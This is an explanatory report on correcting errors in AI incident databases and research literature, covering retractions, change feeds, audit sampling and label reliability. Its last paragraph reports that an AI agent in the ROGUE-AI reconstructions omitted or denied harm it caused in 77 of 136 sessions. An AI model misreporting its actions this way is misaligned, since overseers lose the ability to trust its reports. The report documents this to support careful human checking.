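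In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, journals had retracted every study. One of these used eight trials to compare how often patients felt dizzy after the anti-nausea drug droperidol and after a placebo. A 2014 guideline that used the review had called the safety of such drugs "well established", partly because of "valid meta-analyses".

Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its result, so the table shows how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how many of the original results were wrong. Results changed about as often when the reason for the retraction had nothing to do with the data. CRESS, a French research centre, reports less damage in a smaller study, in which its team recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews in leading medical journals. The new estimate stayed within the original margin of error in 96% of the meta-analyses, and statistical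 significance changed in 11%. Still, in 14% of the reviews, the abstract's findings would have been interpreted meaningfully differently for patient care.

Incident counts should follow a similar pattern. Withdrawing one record barely changes a total of 1,600, but it removes a fifth of a category with five incidents. One bad record is therefore most worrying in small categories, such as a new type of robot or a single hospital's software.

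### Few reviews correct themselves

Xu and colleagues found that most of the affected reviews had never published a correction. Bad timing doesn't excuse 38% of them, which came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The errors also spread to medical guidelines, as 157 guidelines and similar documents had used evidence from the 68 reviews with results that changed substantially.

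Authors who cite retracted trials may not know about the retractions. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this with 27 retracted trials by one research group. They emailed authors from 86 reviews and guidelines that had cited the trials as evidence, sometimes copying in the journal's editor. About half replied. Emailing three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while copying in the editor made little difference.

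Despite the replies, only nine publications had been corrected a year later. Avenell and colleagues had judged that about half of the affected publications would probably have different findings without the retracted trials, but authors whose findings were likely to change were no quicker to act. Avenell and colleagues concluded that emails are inadequate, and that somebody should mark the affected publications until the authors resolve the concerns.

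A much larger trial, reported by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, tested whether emails stop people citing retracted work again. The researchers randomly divided about 15,900 retracted articles into two groups. Their program, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one of the groups. Citations over the following year were practically the same in both groups. Yet the emails were news to many recipients, since 81% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question had been unaware of any of the retractions.

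One likely reason for the failure is that the next person to cite a paper is usually someone who got no email. A repository writes to past users for a different purpose, to get them to fix what they have already published. Avenell's trial is therefore the closer comparison, but its result was also poor. Notices are worth sending because they take little effort and most recipients don't know about the error, but a repository shouldn't depend on them.

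### Warnings that reach the user's own tools

Journals also publish retractions in a form software can read. Crossref, an organisation that registers papers and gives each a permanent identifier called a DOI, lets publishers add a retraction to the paper's metadata, the description that goes with the DOI. Crossref also maintains the Retraction Watch database, which is free to download. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), the database classes each entry as a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement. A program can check a user's library simply by matching the DOIs in it against the database.

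The warnings don't reach every catalogue. Library Learning Space (2024) summarises a study of 441 retractions in public health, in which PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus consistently marked fewer than half. But *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which checked one catalogue, reports that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. A flag doesn't help an author who works from an old PDF, though, and 212 of the 397 had citations from works published at least a year after the retraction.

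Reference managers, the programs that researchers use to store papers and produce bibliographies, put the warning where the author will see it. Zotero, which is free, has checked its users' libraries against the Retraction Watch database since 2019, according to TUB (2026), a German university library. In the post *Available for beta testing*, Zotero team member dstillman explains that the program flags a retracted paper in the user's list and asks for confirmation if the user tries to cite it. This seems better than an email because it also reaches people who haven't cited the paper yet. DeVito and colleagues suggest that such alerts may already be reducing citations, but their trial didn't test that.

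Zotero can only alert users to retractions that appear on the list it uses. HSLS, a university library service, warns that a retraction can take weeks to appear on that list and that an expression of concern triggers no alert. An incident database that copied this design would need to add alerts for disputes.

### What chatbots know about retractions

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of searching a database, and chatbots have done badly at recognising retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models ran offline, so they could use only what they had learned in training. They wrongly described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. The test was meant to be easy, since the articles had attracted a lot of attention and were all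 retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

Offline models may have been trained on data that doesn't include correction notices. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sampled 145 retracted health and biology papers from a large collection of academic papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

AI tools with internet access can look up a paper's status, but they don't always do so. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The questions ranged from a general overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research didn't get all five right for any article.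 The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

Chatbots can also mistake valid papers for retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on the work of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, they identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and mistook almost 18% of his valid papers for retracted ones. They made the same mistake with about 4.5% of papers by other authors called J. Boldt. The chatbots may have judged papers partly by the author's reputation. In Thelwall's test, which used ordinary articles as a comparison, such false alarms were very rare. If chatbots also judge incidents by reputation, they might too readily believe a withdrawn story about a company with many genuine ones.

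These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do considerably better when they search the web. But a search helps only if it turns up the correction. In early December 2026, a chatbot that carefully checked AIID's page for Incident 337 would still have found the uncorrected claim that the car was on cruise control.

Two results suggest that a repository can help by putting warnings in the text of its records and publishing a feed of corrections that companies can add to their tools. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. In a test by MIT Technology Review, relayed by beSpacific, the research tool Consensus used 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. The company has since added retraction data from several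 sources.

Marking the correction in the text matters because other markings get lost. Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that many AI tools let users upload a PDF. If the file has no visible mark, the tool may not detect that the paper is retracted, even if its own search engine would have excluded it.

### What a repository should send out

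People can subscribe to AIID's "new incident notifications and other updates", but AIID doesn't specifically promise to tell them about corrections. Four additions would make corrections much easier to pass on.

**A change feed.** This is a public list of every change, in order, that software can read. For the invented company Norvale Power, the entry for the regulator's finding could look like this:

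```json
{
  "entry": 5120,
  "date": "2026-10-14",
  "incident": 88,
  "version": 5,
  "action": "correction",
  "status": "active",
  "counted": true,
  "field": "homes disconnected",
  "old_value": "about 400",
  "new_value": "231",
  "reason": "new evidence: regulator's final report"
}
```

A tracker that has processed everything up to entry 5119 fetches all later entries and applies them in order. If "counted" changes to false, the tracker removes the incident from its totals. For a merge, the entry also includes the number of the surviving record. The repository never deletes old entries, so a researcher who returns after two years can still apply every change they missed.

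Every row of every export should have a status field that marks the record as active, disputed, withdrawn, merged or outside the current scope. Withdrawn records should stay in the download, even though leaving them out would be simpler, because a user who adds new rows to an old spreadsheet would never notice that one had disappeared. Someone who counts all the rows will then get too high a total, so the repository should print the correct total next to the download link. Since people delete columns they don't need, the title of a withdrawn record should also begin with "WITHDRAWN:" in the file. If editors later restore the record, they should announce that in the feed too, as the Retraction Watch database does with reinstatements.

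**Notices to known users.** A repository can ask people to leave an email address when they download the data, and keep a list of publications that cite it. It should write to these users when an incident is withdrawn, merged or reclassified as involving or not involving AI, and leave minor corrections to the feed. Each message should state which incident changed and what the user needs to recalculate. Messages about a publication should go to several of its authors, given what Avenell and colleagues found about replies. Since most recipients will probably do nothing, the repository should also list the affected publications on the record's page. For example, AIID can tell its readers that a magazine's figure is out of date.

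**A citation with a version.** Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to cite both the incident page and the reports they used. They also ask people who cite their guide to give its version number and date, so that readers can distinguish it from earlier versions. Incident records change more often than the guide does, so they need this even more:

> AI Incident Database, "Incident 337: Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in ..."

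The version identifies the exact text cited, and the access date shows which change-feed entries the author could have seen. An author citing a count would replace the incident title with the snapshot date and the filters, such as "incidents dated 2025, excluding withdrawn and merged records", and link to a list of the incident numbers.

### How a trend can change without any new events

Suppose a database publishes its yearly totals in January 2026. In the spring, its editors clean up the records and find more mistakes in those from 2025, which nobody has had much time to check. In the second half of the year, they add older incidents they had missed.

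| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in January 2026 | 200 | 260 | 30% |
| Withdrawn | −4 | −12 | |
| Merged as duplicates | −6 | −28 | |
| Published in June 2026 | 190 | 220 | 16% |
| Missed incidents added | +5 | +35 | |
| Published in December 2026 | 195 | 255 | 31% |

The clean-up cuts the increase almost in half, although nothing that happened in 2024 or 2025 has changed. A journalist who compares January's figure for 2024 with June's figure for 2025 would get a third answer, 10%, by quoting both figures accurately but from different versions of the database.

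By December the increase is back to about where it started, but the corrections still matter because 50 of the original 460 records are gone and 40 others have been added. If most of the duplicates were about deepfakes and most of the late additions were about self-driving cars, any chart of incident types from January is now badly wrong.

Incident databases routinely add incidents late. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1242* (2025), about a Swedish scam with apparent deepfakes of two well-known doctors, is dated June 9, 2025, but the editors added it on October 21. Anyone who counted June's incidents in September missed it. The latest months in a chart will usually look too low at first, regardless of any later clean-up.

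### What users should do

The most important rule for users is not to treat counts as rates. A rate needs a denominator that measures exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held. If one robotaxi company has 30 recorded incidents over 60 million miles and another has 10 over 5 million, the second has a third as many incidents but four times as many per mile. Atherton and McGregor advise against using counts to compare safety without a defensible denominator and a clear account of the bias in coverage. Even these rates would mislead if reporters followed one company more closely than the other.

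For the same reason, they warn that a company's high count may reflect its wide range of products or how editors have tagged it, and that a sector with no records may still have incidents. AIID's pages also list "related entities", which are mostly names that appear in the same incident. One may have built the system that harmed the other, so the list is not evidence of a partnership.

Anyone who publishes an analysis of incident data should also do the following:

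1. Save the list of incident numbers and versions. Xu and colleagues couldn't reproduce 193 of 4,095 meta-analyses, often because the original reviews had reported their data or methods incompletely.
2. Check the change feed just before publication. If there is no feed, check at least the live pages of the incidents that matter most, since Atherton and McGregor note that an export may lag behind the site.
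3. Calculate the main result again without disputed records and those with weak evidence. If the result depends on two or three incidents, name them.
4. Compare years only within one version of the database.
5. Correct the publication if a later change would alter its conclusion. For a small change, a dated line under the chart is enough.

A newspaper can't recheck every old story each time a database changes, but it is reasonable to expect more from a tracker or yearly index, which people use as a source in its own right. Its publishers should process every change before each new edition and print corrected figures for earlier years next to the old ones, so that readers can tell real changes in incidents from changes in the records.

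## Measuring whether a repository is reliable

Downstream users can apply only the corrections that a repository makes, so they also need some idea of how many errors it has missed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of AI incident databases for misreporting, misclassification and records that don't meet the definition of an incident. Checking every record would take most repositories too long, but checking a random sample can give a good estimate of the error rate.

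### How to audit a sample

1. Deal with the obvious errors. Software can check a whole snapshot for exact duplicates, missing sources, and events dated later than the news reports about them. Researchers who ran similar checks on the EU's database of content-moderation decisions, for *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), found identical duplicates and posts that platforms had supposedly moderated before anyone published them. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records with that kind of error on a single day in May 2024, although this was only about 0.1% of its total for the day.

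2. Draw the sample at random. A computer should pick the records, because editors would probably pick ones they remember, which are likely to be better documented.

3. Find the most detailed source for each record, even if the record doesn't cite it. Incident 337 would pass a check against its own nine reports, because it accurately repeats what Tesla said in 2021. Only the NTSB's later findings reveal the problem.

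4. Write down what the source establishes before reading the record. This stops the auditor from simply looking for confirmation. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used the same method for labels. Their reviewer judged each incident from its text, then saw the AI models' answers, and only then made a final decision.

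5. Sort the records into confirmed, corrected, contradicted and unconfirmed. Among the corrected ones, separate wrong details from wrong key claims, such as whether AI was involved.

A second person should audit part of the sample independently, to show how often auditors disagree.

### The best figures so far

The closest thing to such an audit is ROGUE-AI, in which Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported failures of AI agents. Of the 253 records, 76 needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources, so 78 (31%) had something wrong with them.

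The share of AIID's records that are wrong could be lower or higher than ROGUE-AI's 31%. AI search agents drafted ROGUE-AI's records, so they, rather than the press, may have introduced some of the errors. AIID's editors are supposed to open every source, which should prevent some errors of this kind. But ROGUE-AI's incidents were all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, so new evidence had less time to overturn them than it has had with AIID's older records. The ROGUE-AI incidents also had unusually good sources. Only 29 of the 199 that qualified for the project's next stage relied on news coverage alone.

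Some of the AI checking agents ran on the same models as the search agents, so they may have made the same misreadings. Wang and colleagues report a human spot check of labels, but not of facts.

Wang and colleagues also built 108 offline reconstructions of the incidents and reproduced the harm in 89% of them. The five main models reproduced it in 57, and another 39 worked only with older or weaker models or after adjustments. A reconstruction tests only whether the reported cause is plausible, so 89% is not the share of reports that are true. The reports behind the 12 failures could still be true, because many reports leave out what the agent had seen before it acted.

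### How many records to check

If the 253 incidents had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on the 31% would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.308 × 0.692/253) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

The true error rate would then probably be between 25% and 37%. The seven unconfirmed records add less uncertainty, since the estimate is 32% without them and 34% if they all count as errors. But the incidents came from web searches, and the 25% to 37% range doesn't account for any bias in what those searches found.

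For a chosen margin m, the same formula gives a sample size of n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m². For an error rate of about 30% and a margin of five points, n is 323. A small database needs a somewhat smaller sample, because the sample makes up a noticeable share of the database.

| What the auditor wants to estimate | Sample from AIID (about 1,600 records) | Sample from AIM (about 14,900 records) |
|---|---|---|
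| An error rate near 30%, within 10 points | 77 | 81 |
| An error rate near 30%, within 5 points | 269 | 316 |
| A rate of false incidents near 0.8%, within 0.4 points | 870 | 1,689 |

Although AIM is much larger than AIID, it needs only a slightly larger sample for the first two rows.

Reversals, in which the source contradicts the whole record, are much harder to measure because they are rare. Two in 253 is 0.8%. The simple formula would put the lower end of the range below zero, but the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives 0.2% to 2.8%. For AIID that would mean anywhere from 3 to 45 false incidents, so the earlier estimate of 13 is very rough. To narrow the range to 0.4 points either way, an auditor would have to check more than half of the database. If 13 of AIID's 1,600 records were false, a sample of 100 would have a more than 40% chance of missing them all, and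 the auditor might wrongly announce that the database had no false incidents.

Random sampling is good for estimating the overall error rate but poor for finding false incidents. To find those, an auditor should look at suspicious records, such as ones that rely on a single company's account. The auditor should report the two sets of results separately, because adding suspicious records to the random sample would inflate the estimated error rate.

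A sample is also less informative when its records share sources. Among AIR's agent records, 24% involved real harm, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 29% if the records are treated as independent. When Kumar and colleagues accounted for records from the same website, the range widened to 15% to 38%, about what a sample of 50 unrelated records would give.

### Labels are less reliable than facts

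Researchers count labels as well as incidents, for example to show that malicious use is rising. Labels are harder to audit than facts because there may be no document that shows whether a label is correct.

For ROGUE-AI, two AI models from different companies independently answered six questions about each incident. They disagreed on at least one question for 134 incidents, which is more than half. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

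κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed most on whether there was an attacker and of what kind (kappa 0.88) and least on whether the agent's own decision caused the harm (kappa 0.65). This last label is the closest to a claim that often determines whether an event belongs in an incident database.

As with AIR's confidence levels, percentages alone can be misleading. A third model labeled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones for 92% of incidents on whether there was an attacker, but for only 76% on the root cause. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for both, at 0.68 and 0.70. Since 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker, two labelers could agree on most of them by usually guessing "no attacker".

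One of the researchers also read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and root cause. This is encouraging, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

Labels can differ much more when the incidents come from another collection. Lambros and Wilson work with OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, and they compared its expert ranking of AI risks with 6,639 labeled incidents. As a side check, they classified 46 incidents that another OWASP project had selected, and reproduced only 26% of the labels. Picking at random from their 20 categories would match about 5%, so this is better than guessing, but the two sets of labels are clearly not interchangeable. (The kappa of 0.20 in the same study compares two rankings of risks, so it doesn't measure agreement between labelers.)

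Accuracy also varied widely between categories. The AI models were right 93% of the time when they labeled an incident as prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text hijacks a model, but 13% of the time when they labeled one as a weakness in a vector database, a component of some AI systems. To measure accuracy, Lambros and Wilson hand-checked 323 classifications, all from software security databases. None came from the news-based incidents in AIAAIC, which are much more like AIID's records.

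Labelers often disagree because the categories are unclear. A political deepfake video, for example, could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that uses video to get past safety filters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders on texts from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same texts. Clearer instructions reduced the disagreement. A repository whose labelers keep disagreeing should therefore rewrite its definitions before it looks for better labelers.

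For the same reason, AI labels can match expert agreement and still be unreliable. MIT tells users of its incident tracker that the AI labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. An AI model could match that and still produce severity ratings too unreliable to use for a single incident. The researchers also improved the instructions for one set of labels using the same ten incidents they tested on, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. They plan a larger study with a separate set of incidents.

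### AIM's written reasons

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM uses language models to label each event, then each article about it. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one.

In August 2025, Swedish media reported that the deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, had given a speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had made up and attributed to the journalist Elina Pahnke. Busch apologised. AIM's record, OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, lists eight articles. The software classified four as an "AI incident" and four as "complementary information", meaning background or reactions. According to the explanation for one article, the event harmed Pahnke's reputation. According to the explanation for another, about the same quotation and apology, the event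 involved no direct or indirect harm.

Some of the difference may come from the articles, since a few focused on experts' reactions. But a four-to-four split has no majority, and the published method doesn't cover ties. AIM labeled the event an "AI incident" and gave a confident reason without mentioning the disagreement, so a reader would have to go through all eight articles to notice it.

Written reasons make mistakes easier to find. When AIM labeled a South Korean fraud-detection system an "AI incident", much like the Brazilian bank's tool, the reason on the OECD page showed that the software had applied the definition too broadly by including "prevention of harm". The MIT tracker also stores a short reason for each label, but spot checks still found misclassified incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A reason helps people check a label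 but isn't evidence that the label is right, because a language model can write a plausible argument for either answer.

AIM's schedule is a bigger problem for corrections. The software writes the summary and labels when it creates a record, and adds new articles for only four days. The OECD warns that an article published after that is likely to become a separate event. The NTSB released its first findings 23 days after the Spring crash. If AIM had recorded the crash on the first day, those findings would probably have become a second record or never been added to the first.

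### A scorecard

An audit gives an error rate for one date. Four other measures show whether a repository is likely to find and fix its errors.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with a primary source | Records that cite a court filing, official finding, company admission or similar document, divided by all active records | Rejecting poorly documented harms also raises it |
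| Age of the last check | The median number of days since an editor last looked for new evidence | An editor can update the date without looking |
| Time from new evidence to correction | The share of affected records that editors corrected within 90 days of the evidence becoming public | It leaves out evidence that nobody has found |
| Share of changes explained | Changes with a specific reason, divided by all changes | Changing very little makes a high score easy |

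The third measure uses a deadline because an average correction time would leave out records that haven't been corrected. Suppose new evidence affects ten records, and editors correct four after an average of 20 days but never correct the other six. The average looks quick, but only 40% of the records were corrected within 90 days. An average would also exclude Incident 337, which by December 5, 2026 had gone 1,396 days without a correction since the NTSB's final report.

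An outsider can estimate the first measure from a random sample. The second requires a "last checked" date for each record, and the fourth requires a public edit history that gives reasons. A repository's inability to supply these is also evidence about its reliability. Combining the four measures into one score would be unwise, because a repository could then make up for stale records by explaining its few edits well.

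### Editor hours and what to check first

If it takes half an hour to find the best source for a record and compare the two, the smallest AIID sample in the table above (77 records) would take about 39 hours, or one working week. The sample of 269 would take about 135 hours, and checking all 1,600 incidents would take 800 hours, or 20 weeks. The half hour is a guess, so an auditor should time the first 20 records before making any commitments.

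The one-week sample is the most realistic yearly audit for a database with two incident editors. A margin of ten points is wide, but still distinguishes a database with errors in 10% of its records from one with errors in 30% or more.

Outside the audit, editors should start with the records where an hour of work is likely to do the most good. They can roughly rank records by multiplying the chance that a key claim is wrong by the number of publications known to use the record, then dividing by the hours needed to check it. The table uses invented records and numbers.

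| Record | Chance of a wrong key claim | Known uses | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash, based on the company's account, with a final official report now available | 40% | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Chatbot's false advice, confirmed by a court | 2% | 200 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Local phone scam, based on one news story | 20% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A court has already confirmed the most cited record, so it isn't the first to review. Editors should give a record higher priority if it accuses a named person or belongs to a category with few incidents, because the number of known uses doesn't reflect either factor.

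A good first step is to list records, such as Incident 337, whose sources all predate the end of an official investigation.

With this score, editors would never get to the phone scam. They could spend one hour in four on records chosen at random, which would also give them a head start on the next audit.

### When AI tools help and when they add errors

AI tools are most useful for helping editors find records that may need updating. They can search for new court rulings and official reports and compare them with hundreds of old records. Running costs are small. Wang and colleagues spent about $21 collecting their incidents.

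Suppose 480 of AIID's 1,600 records contain an error, and an AI tool flags 80% of those records and 20% of the correct ones. Editors who checked only the 608 flagged records would find 384 of the 480 records with errors in 304 hours, compared with 800 hours to check every record. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged records to estimate how many errors the tool is missing.

A person should make the final decision. ROGUE-AI's AI reviewers and automatic checks examined 26 reconstructions and rejected all 8 faulty ones, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. False alarms only waste time if an editor checks each one, but software that acted on them directly could remove many real incidents. If AIID had 13 false incidents and a tool with the same rates (flagging 80% of false incidents and 20% of real ones) withdrew everything it flagged, it would remove about 10 false incidents and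 317 real ones.

AI tools are riskier when they write the records. Popchanovska and colleagues used one language model to extract statements from news articles and a second to check 375 of those statements against the articles. The second model judged 87% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or left out who made the claim, which in an incident record would present an allegation as a fact. Errors were more common for articles in languages other than English. A faithful statement can still be false, because the article itself may be wrong.

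Labels for rare events need particular care. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tested an AI system that labels mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. The system marked 40 of 474 test passages as describing harm, and all 40 were false alarms. One of the classifiers that Lambros and Wilson tested never labeled anything "out of scope", although about 38% of the human-checked incidents belonged there. A tool without that option can't flag records that don't belong in the database.

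Using several models helps with some of these problems. An editor should look at any record where their outputs differ. Even matching outputs may all be wrong, because the models were given the same article and may have been trained on much of the same data.

Editors should ask an AI checker for a link and an exact quotation for every claim it confirms, and should themselves check each quotation against the source. An agent's own statement that it did the work properly is not enough. In the ROGUE-AI reconstructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm.
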